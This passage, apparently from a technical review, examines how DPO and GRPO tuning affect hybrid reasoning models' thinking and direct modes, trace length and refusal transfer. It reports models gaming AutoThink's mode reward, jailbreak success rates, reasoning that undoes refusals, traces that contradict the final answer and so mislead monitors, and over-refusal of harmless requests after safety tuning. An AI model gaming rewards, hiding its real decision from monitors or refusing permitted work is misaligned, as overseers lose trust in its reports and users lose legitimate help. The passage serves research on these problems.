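A stable average also does not guarantee stable performance, and neither group reports its trained models' accuracy with thinking on. Yang and colleagues report this accuracy in *Mid-Think* for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B after GRPO in direct mode. They trained the models on 5,000 maths problems before testing on AIME, and on 5,000 science questions before testing on GPQA. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens before and after training.

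| Model and test | Direct accuracy | Direct length | Thinking accuracy | Thinking length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 21.3% → 62.9% | 4,520 → 13,591 | 71.6% → 72.0% | 16,847 → 18,980 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 37.5% → 47.8% | 1,335 → 4,435 | 60.9% → 59.6% | 9,008 → 9,047 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 20.0% → 36.7% | 4,605 → 17,421 | 68.7% → 69.3% | 16,699 → 20,551 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 36.9% → 40.4% | 1,560 → 6,871 | 53.2% → 48.7% | 8,729 → 10,774 |

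Thinking accuracy barely changed in three of the four cases, but Qwen3-4B lost 4.5 points on GPQA. Direct-mode training may not be the specific cause, because the same model's score also fell, to 47.3 per cent, when Yang and colleagues trained it in thinking mode. In all four cases, thinking accuracy was higher after training in direct mode than after training in thinking mode.

A model can keep its accuracy in thinking mode and still produce longer outputs there. In three cases, thinking outputs grew by 13 to 23 per cent, and users would pay for the extra length without getting better answers.

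Qwen3-8B could have skipped an occasional reasoning trace without lowering these scores much, because after training it answers 63 per cent of the AIME problems correctly in direct mode. The long outputs suggest that it usually did produce a trace, but a count of valid traces would show how often.

### When direct mode moves away from thinking

Direct-mode training can move a model away from thinking mode. This happened with two of Liu and Honavar's MiniCPM models, which also lost accuracy. SFT reduced one model's accuracy from 18.0 to 16.2 per cent, and self-distillation reduced the other's to 6.8 per cent.

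Undoing the movement in these two models means pushing them towards thinking mode, which raised their accuracy to 17.9 and 8.5 per cent. Doubling the push raised it to 20.1 and 9.8 per cent. These small improvements are further evidence that counter-steering can improve a model's accuracy as well as damage it. The movement away from thinking explains nearly all of the small loss after SFT, but only about a sixth of the loss after self-distillation.

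Liu and Honavar attribute both failures to the style of the training data. The traces are full of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which also appear in Qwen3's reasoning. MiniCPM's reasoning uses words such as "since" and "similarly" more. GRPO, which trains on the model's own answers, improved all three models. The answers in a public preference dataset may not match the style of the engineer's model either.

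### SmolLM3 and the length penalty

After releasing SmolLM3, Hugging Face tried using GRPO to improve the model's direct mode without greatly changing the length of its answers. It trained on part of Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 maths problems with verified answers. The reward rose, but reasoning leaked into direct mode, making its answers much longer and very similar to those in thinking mode. In one answer, about a train passing a jogger, the model repeatedly wrote "Wait" to check a conversion or reconsider the question.

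To prevent this, Hugging Face added a penalty for long answers. For an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, it adds the following amount to the reward:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

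$L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and the penalty grows over the last $L_{\text{cache}}$ tokens before it. For example, if $L_{\max}$ is 3,000 and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is 500, an answer of 2,500 tokens loses nothing, one of 2,750 loses 0.5, and one of 3,100 loses 1.

Hugging Face tried penalties from 1,500 to 4,000 tokens and found that 2,500 to 3,000 gave the best compromise. Penalties in that range nearly doubled SmolLM3's AIME 2025 score after preference tuning and kept its direct answers from growing too long. Hugging Face does not report how these runs affected thinking mode.

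A length limit is better at limiting the extra tokens leakage adds than at preventing leakage. Liu and Honavar cut off answers at 8,192 tokens during GRPO, and about half of the gain still depended on the thinking direction. The limit also seems to affect how much direct mode changes. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and it then averaged 7,200 tokens per answer. Yang and colleagues allowed 16,000, and their model averaged 13,600 and was considerably more accurate, but the two runs also differed in their data and amount of training.

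Rewarding a model for choosing direct mode can also fail. AutoThink, a method for teaching models when to think, gives a higher reward to correct answers in direct mode and identifies the mode from how the output begins, so the model could begin in direct mode, reason anyway and still earn the higher reward. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) reports that, after AutoThink's first stage of training, supposedly direct answers averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 11,976 for thinking answers.

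*TACLer* (2026) suggests that such behaviour may occur because a model without a reasoning trace writes out more steps in its answer to avoid mistakes. The paper argues for training both modes together, so that better reasoning in thinking mode leads to shorter direct answers. Hugging Face found this kind of joint training unstable on SmolLM3.

### What preference pairs might do

None of these experiments used preference pairs, so we can only infer how DPO would affect the boundary between the modes. The best starting point is the reason GRPO causes leakage.

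Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 256 training problems from the original Qwen3-8B and divided them into groups of five. Within the groups, correct answers resembled reasoning traces slightly more than wrong ones, so GRPO also reinforces this resemblance. A single training step moved the model 0.75 per cent of the way from direct to thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the rewards within each group, the model moved 0.22 per cent in the opposite direction. The answers were the same in both cases, so the shift came from which ones were rewarded.

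Leakage can also come from a teacher in thinking mode. In one experiment in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Qwen3-1.7B wrote answers in direct mode and learned from a copy of itself that scored them in thinking mode. Its accuracy improved even when the copy saw only the problem. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned some of the copy's thinking behaviour. DPO has no teacher in thinking mode, so any leakage would have to come from the preference pairs.

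DPO, like GRPO, learns from a contrast between answers. By the same approximation as for reasoning traces, a small DPO step should move direct mode towards thinking if training on the preferred answers would move it that way more than training on the rejected ones would.

This is most likely when the pairs reward correctness. If a developer samples several direct answers to a maths problem, as T-pro 2.0 did for its prompts, and prefers a correct one to a wrong one, the contrast is nearly the same as in GRPO. The effect would probably be smaller with a fixed set of pairs, which cannot reinforce longer answers as the model produces more of them.

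Preferences for concise answers may have the opposite effect, especially if the rejected answers contain hesitation, self-checking or every step of the working. The harm to direct mode might be modest. When Liu and Honavar pushed the original Qwen3-8B away from thinking by the full distance between the modes, its accuracy in direct mode fell from 17.8 to 11.1 per cent.

Shorter answers do not necessarily contain less reasoning. Liu and Honavar steered Qwen3-8B towards the style of the final answers it gives after thinking. This cut the length of its direct answers from 4,268 to 2,057 tokens, while accuracy fell by only two points and the density of reflective words stayed the same. Training on a preference for concise chat replies could likewise shorten answers by removing padding. If annotators prefer longer replies because they are friendlier or more detailed, the model may learn to write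 more without reasoning more.

The effect on thinking mode is harder to predict. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy can hold steady when direct mode changes a lot, but also show that rewarding direct answers can lengthen the output in thinking mode. If the effect also works in reverse, preference pairs that favour brevity could shorten the thinking traces.

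## Accuracy and reasoning length after preference tuning

Preference tuning can improve a model's reasoning when the preference pairs contain reasoning traces. The developers who found this also found that too much training easily degrades the thinking mode. There is much less evidence about tuning only on direct answers and then turning thinking on.

### SmolLM3

Hugging Face tuned SmolLM3 in direct mode on the Tülu 3 comparisons and in thinking mode on its own pairs, in which Qwen3-32B's output was preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's. In a first trial, it used only Tülu 3's instruction-following prompts and compared several losses. APO-zero raised scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by 15 to 20 points in both modes and did best overall on tests unlike the training data.

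The team then varied three settings and tested each mode separately.

| Setting | Range | Thinking mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000001 to 0.00001 | Improved at about a tenth of the SFT rate, got worse above that | Steadier, best at 0.000005 |
| $\beta$ | 0.01 to 0.99 | Best at 0.1 | Best at 0.1, but similar at several values |
| Number of pairs | 2,000 to 340,000 | Fell somewhat beyond 100,000 | Stable |

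Direct mode did best at a quarter of the SFT learning rate of 0.00002, but thinking mode was already losing accuracy at that rate. An engineer who tested only direct answers could therefore choose a learning rate that harms thinking mode. Hugging Face settled on 0.000001, a twentieth of the SFT rate, partly because a single coding test accounted for most of direct mode's advantage at the higher rate. It generally advises trying rates 5 to 20 times smaller than the SFT rate, but the highest rate in that range is above the point at which SmolLM3's thinking mode began to lose accuracy.

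The number of preference pairs mattered less than the learning rate. Hugging Face trained the released model on 169,000 pairs, although thinking scores had started to fall with fewer. It also found that training on much smaller datasets improved on the SFT model.

These results show that SmolLM3's thinking mode is sensitive to preference tuning, but they don't isolate the effect of direct pairs. The thinking pairs may have caused some of the damage, for example by teaching habits from Qwen3's traces that didn't suit SmolLM3. They may also have protected the thinking mode from the direct pairs. To separate these effects, Hugging Face would have had to repeat the runs without the thinking pairs.

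The released model's scores, such as 36.7 per cent on AIME 2025 with thinking and 9.3 per cent without, don't isolate the effect of preference tuning either, because they also reflect how its weights were blended afterwards. Scores on long documents had dropped, mainly because of the earlier training on reasoning text, so Hugging Face averaged the weights of several preference-tuned versions and blended in 10 per cent of an older checkpoint.

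### What the beta results mean

A high $\beta$ keeps a model close to the reference model, although Hugging Face's guide states the opposite. This is because the weight on a preference pair shrinks as the preferred answer gains log-probability relative to the rejected one, and a higher $\beta$ makes it shrink sooner. After a relative gain of 20 units, the weight $c$ falls from 0.5 to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$ with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.01$, it is still $\sigma(-0.2) \approx 0.45$, so the pair affects training almost as strongly as at the start. The gradient also contains $\beta$ as a factor, but AdamW, the usual optimiser, largely cancels it by rescaling the updates. APO-zero's gradient shrinks in a similar way.

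Hugging Face found that beta values below 0.1 made SmolLM3 worse than it had been before preference tuning. It concluded that fitting the preferences matters more than staying near the reference model. But a lower beta normally lets the model move further from the reference, so the same result suggests that SmolLM3 had drifted too far. This is consistent with the learning-rate results, in which larger updates also harmed the thinking mode.

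An engineer who follows the guide's warning that high values of $\beta$ may erase abilities might set it to 0.01 to protect the thinking mode, but this would let the model drift further from the reference model. It is safer to start at 0.1 or somewhat above.

### Olmo 3

Ai2 built 200,000 pairs for its Think models the same way Hugging Face did, with traces from the same two Qwen3 models. For the separate Instruct models, it used about 260,000 pairs of direct answers. Some came from the same two models with thinking off, and a GPT model ranked the others. The table gives scores from *Olmo 3* for the 7-billion-parameter versions before and after DPO.

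| Test | Think, before | Think, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 6.7 | 23.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 7.2 | 20.4 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 65.1 | 79.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 21.8 | 43.3 |

DPO made the Think model better at hard maths and coding, though slightly worse at following instructions. According to Hugging Face's summary of Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, DPO on sampled solutions also raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 43.3 to 50.0 per cent. DPO therefore does not inherently harm reasoning, and any damage in the engineer's run would more likely come from the content of her preference pairs or from training too hard.

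Ai2 also tested SFT on the preferred Qwen3-32B traces alone. Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5 per cent, and every score dropped. DPO on the same traces, each paired with a much weaker one, raised the average to 72.9 per cent. Ai2 suggests that copying the Qwen3-32B traces made the model worse because they were weaker than the data it had already learned from, but that it could still learn from the difference between the strong and weak traces. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss may cause the same problem, since a recent hybrid model may already write better answers than those in an old chat dataset.

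The idea of learning from the difference comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which trained a Tülu 3 model on many sets of answer pairs. Results improved as the gap in quality between the two answers grew, then levelled off. But in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B changed average scores by less than a point for several non-reasoning models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

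Ai2 started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT weights rather than from the base model, so Instruct had learned to reason before Ai2 trained it on more than two million prompts with direct answers. This start raised the average score of an intermediate version from 44.5 to 47.8 per cent, and its answers were short, with "no remnants of thinking traces". So a model can stop writing traces and still benefit from having learned to write them. However, SFT had already removed the traces before DPO began, so we can't tell from this case whether DPO alone would remove them. Instruct also has no thinking mode, so there is no thinking score to compare.

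### Why preference data favours long answers

In many preference datasets, the preferred answer is usually the longer one. Ai2 found this in both kinds of direct-answer pair it made for Instruct. The preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs ranked by a GPT model, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the strong-against-weak pairs. Automatic judges tend to rate answers with more information as more helpful, and large models write longer answers than small ones. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), human annotators also prefer the longer of two equally good answers.

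Not every judge has this bias, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could tell correct solutions to school maths problems from wrong ones. An old DeBERTa-based model chose correctly 84 per cent of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 50 per cent when it was concise. Ai2's Llama-based reward model showed the opposite pattern, choosing correctly 56 per cent of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 81 per cent when it was concise. Ranking a model's own answers with a recent reward model might therefore create a bias towards brevity.

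DPO quickly learns a length bias because it sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If the preferred answer is 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, the preferred answer's total rises by 5 more than the rejected one's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. *SteadyThought* (2026) also describes DPO as sensitive to length and contrasts it with SimPO, which normalises for length.

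DPO also affects when the model produces the marker that ends an answer. If the rejected answer stops after 100 tokens and the preferred one after 600, DPO makes stopping less likely at 100 tokens and more likely at 600. Over many such pairs, the model learns to write longer answers.

To limit this effect, Ai2 removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The tuned model then wrote much shorter answers, which Ai2's staff almost always preferred when they tried the model. It also scored lower on AIME and MATH, where a model without a thinking mode benefits from writing out more steps. After reinforcement learning, though, the model that had started with shorter answers did better overall. Ai2 suspects it made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer.

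### How the bias could reach the trace

The engineer's pairs train the model to end its answers. A reasoning trace ends with a closing think tag, which is a different token from the one that ends an answer and comes after very different text. In thinking mode, the final answer follows that tag, much like the answers in her training data. A preference for longer answers might therefore lengthen only the final answer and not the trace.

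Because both modes share weights, a general tendency to explain more or stop sooner, if learned in training, could still affect the model's reasoning. GRPO in direct mode usually lengthened Qwen3's thinking outputs as well as its direct answers, which is a partial precedent. Fixed preference pairs of short chat answers would presumably have a weaker effect.

Even a slight influence could change the length noticeably. Suppose, as a rough model, that the closing tag has a 1 in 4,000 chance of following each token of a trace, which makes the average trace 4,000 tokens long. If tuning raises the log-odds of that tag by 0.2, the average falls to about 3,300 tokens, an 18 per cent drop. Reducing the log-odds of an opening think tag by the same amount, from 6.9 to 6.7, would leave its probability at 99.9 per cent. Real traces don't end at random, but the comparison suggests that their length can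 change well before the switch visibly fails.

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of trace length before and after DPO, using Olmo 3 Think checkpoints on MATH-500. The average trace grew 14 per cent, from 2,671 tokens after SFT to 3,051 after DPO, while accuracy fell from 94.5 to 93.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning then lengthened the average trace to 3,664 tokens, and accuracy rose to 95.2 per cent. The DPO preference pairs contained reasoning traces, so these results show only what DPO does when it trains the reasoning itself.

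Rodionov and colleagues also found that the text around a question can change trace length far more than this. When they put a long passage of Shakespeare before each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace fell from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. Its direct answers shrank much less, from 1,664 tokens to 1,348. Adding even a few hundred tokens shortened the traces by 18 per cent. If the engineer adds a long system prompt when she deploys the tuned model, she may blame DPO for a drop in length that the prompt caused.

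### Training a model to reason more briefly

SFT can shorten reasoning traces drastically where DPO barely changes them. In *Less is More Tokens*, Waheed, Mitra and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to summarise long reasoning traces for about 125,000 maths problems, with shorter summaries for easier problems. They trained models on the summaries in SFT and used them as the preferred answers in DPO, with the original traces as the rejected answers, so both methods favoured brevity. The table shows accuracy and average output length in tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model.

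| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0%, 6,360 | 86.0%, 3,050 | 88.0%, 553 |
| SFT | 8.4%, 864 | 75.4%, 474 | 88.5%, 244 |
| DPO | 25.0%, 6,584 | 86.0%, 3,062 | 89.2%, 592 |
| SFT, then DPO | 31.7%, 5,724 | 88.8%, 2,745 | 86.9%, 498 |

SFT cut the average output length on AIME by 86 per cent, and accuracy fell by about three-quarters. On GSM8K's easier problems, it more than halved output length without reducing accuracy. DPO left output lengths almost unchanged, but the AIME score fell by ten points, or three of the contest's 30 problems, and accuracy also fell on two other contests. Waheed and colleagues nevertheless write that DPO matched or improved accuracy.

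Likelihood displacement could explain why DPO didn't shorten traces even though every pair favoured the shorter one. GPT-4o-mini's summaries were unlike the model's own reasoning, so DPO could lower its loss by making the long traces less likely without making the summaries likely enough for the model to generate. Truncation may also have contributed. Training cut off every sequence at 4,096 tokens, and many of the rejected traces were probably longer than that, in which case the model wasn't trained on their endings.

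The last row of the table is harder to explain, because DPO on the same kind of pair restored most of the original trace length after SFT had taught the model to write short traces. DPO may have made the learned summaries less likely too, causing the model to return to its older way of reasoning. If so, a preference stage can change trace length in the opposite direction to its data.

Methods related to DPO can shorten reasoning when designed to do so. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) built preference pairs from outputs the model could produce and used a loss meant to control length. This shortened outputs substantially and largely preserved accuracy. Such outputs are already fairly likely under the model, which probably makes it easier to shift the model towards the shorter ones.

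All these pairs contained reasoning traces. If DPO can leave trace length unchanged even when every pair rewards a shorter trace, pairs of chat answers may well affect length less. But they could also change it unintentionally, as the odd result after SFT suggests.

### When a shorter trace is no worse

Suppose the engineer's model reasons for 6,000 tokens before tuning and 4,000 after. Whether the model got worse depends on what the missing 2,000 tokens did.

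Comparing short and long traces from the same model can mislead, because models write more on problems that are hard for them. For example, Wang and Reid (2026) found in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* that longer traces from Qwen3-4B were more often wrong, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy. To remove this effect, they sampled many solutions to each MATH-500 problem from 25 models. They then paired solutions from the same model if both followed the same plan and one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so that it couldn't simply compare answers.

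Among 13 reasoning models that included Qwen3, the longer solutions were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on average. For five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, however, the longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate. With Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge of the plans, the differences were −0.7 points for the 13 models and +3.2 points for the five DeepSeek models.

Wang and Reid also had a model label what the extra tokens did, without telling it which solutions were correct. Restating and elaborating made no difference. Where longer solutions did better, they more often checked a result or tested it by substituting it back into the problem. In another experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote traces to be longer or shorter while keeping the same calculations, and the longer versions typically improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The gains depended on how well the extra text was written, and some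 were too small to distinguish from chance.

So the engineer's model could lose a third of its trace without losing accuracy if the lost text was only repetition. But Wang and Reid compared outputs from unchanged models, and tuning could also make a model choose worse plans or skip its checks. This is probably what happened to Waheed and colleagues' SFT model. Longer solutions helped its model family by only two or three points, which is far too little to explain a fall from 35 to 8 per cent. Training on the summaries must have made it leave out reasoning that it needed.

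When a reasoning trace gets shorter, checking can shrink more than the search for an answer. In Rodionov and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant text, the part of Qwen3-32B's trace before its first candidate answer shrank by 12 per cent, while the part after it, where the model verifies the answer, shrank by 36 per cent.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) shows that training can have a similar effect. It compares Qwen3-8B trained in thinking mode with GRPO and with SDPO, a self-distillation method that is not a form of DPO. Both methods shortened the output and reduced expressions of uncertainty, and accuracy on the training problems was about the same. But on the harder AIME 2024, accuracy fell steadily with SDPO, which had removed more of these expressions. Some of the original hedging was unnecessary, but the model needed part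 of it for hard problems.

Whether shorter traces appear to reduce accuracy also depends on the test problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often the untrained models answered them correctly. Trace length had little effect on accuracy for questions the models nearly always or almost never solved. For questions they solved some of the time, accuracy was highest when the trace was about as long as a typical correct one or slightly shorter, and fell when it was much shorter or much longer. Problems that a model solves only some of the time are therefore the most useful for testing whether shorter traces reduce its accuracy.

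### DPO on direct answers, tested with thinking on

The published experiment closest to the engineer's is a side test in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a paper on how models use long documents. The paper studies retrieval heads, the attention heads that find and copy information from earlier text. Its preference pairs consist of a preferred answer from an intact model and a rejected answer from the same model with these heads disabled. In the main Qwen3 experiments, the answers included reasoning traces. In the side test, the researchers removed the traces, trained Qwen3 with DPO on the remaining direct answers, and tested it with thinking on.

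The model trained with direct-answer DPO matched or beat the one trained with traces on five of seven kinds of long-document task, so this training doesn't have to ruin a hybrid model's thinking mode. The comparison doesn't show whether both models always wrote a trace, or whether their traces were equally long. The tasks involved finding, ranking, citing and summarising information, which a model may do well with little reasoning.

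*Ada-RS* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could be trained to think only when a request to use a software tool required it. After SFT, the model thought about half the time. After DPO on simply constructed pairs, it still thought every time. DPO on pairs chosen with a reward for efficiency did reduce how often it thought. This suggests that ordinary DPO doesn't easily switch off thinking, even when that is the goal, but that the choice of pairs can change this.

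Nobody appears to have published the length of a hybrid model's reasoning traces before and after DPO on direct answers. Judging from results on preference pairs that include traces, a large drop in length seems unlikely at a low learning rate and with $\beta$ near 0.1. A moderate change in either direction is quite possible, and scores on chat, summarising or easy maths would probably not reveal it.

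## Whether behaviour taught in direct answers reaches the thinking mode

The engineer wanted a friendlier assistant, so she will also ask whether the model is still friendlier when it thinks first. Her preference pairs trained the answer that follows an empty think block. In thinking mode the answer follows a trace, and its probability is an average over all the traces the model might write:

$$P_{\text{thinking}}(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

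The training loss on direct answers includes neither the probability of a reasoning trace nor the probability of an answer given that trace. Most research on the question concerns refusals. Suppose a model has learned to refuse a certain kind of request 95 per cent of the time in direct mode. In thinking mode, 60 per cent of its traces end with a decision to refuse, after which it refuses 98 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent end with a decision to help, after which it refuses 10 per cent of the time. Its overall refusal rate in thinking mode is then $0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.10 \approx 63$ per cent.

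This total hides three outcomes. In 59 per cent of cases the refusal has transferred, and the trace supports it. In 4 per cent the model refuses after a trace that leads to the opposite decision, which would mislead anyone who monitors the trace. In 36 per cent the reasoning has undone the refusal. (In the remaining 1 per cent, the model decides to refuse and then helps.)

### Refusals trained without reasoning

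The most direct test is to fine-tune a model with reasoning disabled and then turn reasoning on, as *Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) did. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye et al., 2025) used a similar design to teach refusals. Its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data contained 1,000 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), each answered with an empty think block and the same one-sentence apology. It also included 100 harmless requests with answers from DeepSeek-R1, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

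For comparison, they trained the same models on refusals that followed short reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then tested each model on 50 harmful questions in three forms: as written, rewritten to be persuasive, and revised repeatedly by an attacking program. The table shows the share of attacks that produced an unsafe response, and the average score on two maths tests and a coding test.

| Model | Attacks, before | Attacks, direct refusals | Attacks, short reasoning | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, direct refusals | Reasoning, short reasoning |
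|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 63.3% | 7.3% | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 34.7% | 6.0% | 47.2 | 44.3 | 42.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 26.7% | 1.3% | 73.5 | 54.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 80.0 | 66.8 | 77.0 |

The same data affected the models differently. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the refusals did not transfer, and 95 of 150 attacks succeeded both before and after training. However, the model's refusal rate on harmless test requests rose from 0.8 to 10 per cent. In Qwen3-14B, the only hybrid, just two attacks succeeded. For the three models without a direct mode, including a little reasoning in the training data made the refusals far more reliable.

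Qwen3-14B may have reasoned about each harmful request and decided to refuse, or it may have copied the empty think block along with the apology. In the second case, the behaviour reached thinking mode only because the model had stopped thinking on such requests. The attack results fit both explanations, but the second seems more likely, because Twist and colleagues saw Qwen3-8B leave its traces empty in this way on prompts like those in its training data. Qwen3-14B's other scores also fit that pattern. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at 80.8 per cent, which it could hardly have achieved without reasoning, while its coding score fell from 63.9 to 25.9.

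If both answers in a pair begin with an empty thinking block, plain DPO doesn't directly train the model to write one, so the model should continue to reason about harmful requests. It would then have to still refuse after a full reasoning trace, which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed to do. The property of DPO that protects the thinking mode may therefore also make it harder for direct answers to change how the model behaves in that mode.

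### What direct refusals cost in reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, compared training on direct refusals with training on reasoned ones, using three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. The direct refusals still included a reasoning trace, but it was always the same line, "I should not answer this question!" The reasoned refusals came from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning about each request. The researchers trained all of each model's weights on 1,000 examples from each dataset separately, five times over. They measured the share of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions, and accuracy on GPQA.

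| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, direct | Harmful, reasoned | GPQA, before | GPQA, direct | GPQA, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% |

Training on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but afterwards no model scored above 40.4 per cent on GPQA, which was the score of their common ancestor, an ordinary chat model, before any reasoning training. Training on reasoned refusals reduced accuracy less, but it also improved safety much less, and it did not make LIMO-32B any safer.

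*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance that safety training causes. If $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$ is a model's reasoning score before this training and $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ its score afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta_r = \mathcal{J}_r(\theta) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0),$$

and the model has paid a tax if $\Delta_r$ is negative. Averaged over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500, s1.1-32B went from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent with direct refusals, a tax of 30.9 points. With reasoned refusals it scored 56.3 per cent, a tax of 7.1.

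How much reasoning ability a model loses to safety training depends heavily on the training method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on refusals with LoRA makes models about as safe as full fine-tuning does, while keeping their reasoning close to the original. This held across several model sizes and architectures, and even a rank-1 update, the smallest possible with LoRA, was enough.

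Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, trained small hybrid Qwen3 models with LoRA on the direct refusals from *Safety Tax*. The reasoning score below is an average over AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA. StrongReject and WildJailbreak are sets of harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers, StrongReject | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest |
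|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 → 40.6 | 66.5% → 11.8% | 52.8% → 36.3% | 5.2% → 83.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 → 64.0 | 36.1% → 5.8% | 51.1% → 35.8% | 1.2% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 → 74.3 | 8.3% → 3.2% | 43.0% → 36.2% | 0.8% → 32.0% |

The tax nearly vanished in the two larger models. However, the models also refused many harmless requests, and more than a third of the answers on WildJailbreak were still harmful. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that sound dangerous rather than to work out which requests are actually dangerous.

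The refusals of harmless requests probably stem more from the lack of harmless examples in the training data than from the lack of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also trained on direct refusals, but they included 100 harmless requests from XSTest itself, and their models refused at most 10 per cent of the other XSTest requests. An engineer who adds refusals to a chat dataset already has plenty of harmless prompts.

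In Lee and colleagues' own method, the model writes its training data in thinking mode. They tell it that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the outputs that a safety classifier accepts, and train on them without the instruction. They also train on the model's ordinary responses to harmless requests. After this training, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers to 29.2 per cent of the WildJailbreak requests, refused 2 per cent of the XSTest requests, and had a reasoning score of 64.4. Teaching the behaviour in thinking mode produced a better result on both counts, though the harmless examples also contributed.

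Using LoRA does not guarantee that a model will keep its reasoning traces. Twist and colleagues also used it, and Qwen3-8B still lost all its traces on chemistry. The reasoning scores also do not show how a model handles the kind of requests it was trained on. It may skip its trace on those requests and still score just as well on a maths test.

### How reasoning undoes a refusal

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that models comply more readily with malicious requests when their reasoning is strengthened, either by a prompt to reason before answering or by fine-tuning on maths problems with written-out reasoning. Turning on thinking mode is much like adding that prompt, since neither changes the model's weights, so a developer who checked refusals only in direct mode could miss harmful answers in thinking mode.

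Zhang and colleagues found one way this happens. In many of its reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 rejects the harmful core of a request but hesitates over its harmless-looking framing, such as an instruction to play a character, which they call weak vacillation. Safety filters miss these traces because they contain nothing harmful, so filtering the data raised their share from 33 to 66 per cent. When the researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the filtered data, 45 per cent of attacks succeeded. Also removing the traces with weak vacillation cut this to 21 per cent, whereas removing only the other faulty traces made no difference.

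A model's decision to refuse can also change at the end of its trace. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked how strongly several partly safety-trained reasoning models tended towards refusal across their own traces. The tendency held through the early reasoning but dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the trace. In a hybrid model, direct-answer training acts on what comes right after the same closing tag, so it might strengthen refusals where they fail. That effect may not carry over to thinking mode, because the tag follows an empty block in training but a long trace in thinking mode, and that trace may have considered helping.

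Some of DeepSeek-R1's outputs also show the reverse fault, in which the reasoning trace ends with a decision to refuse but the answer complies.

### Character trained with DPO

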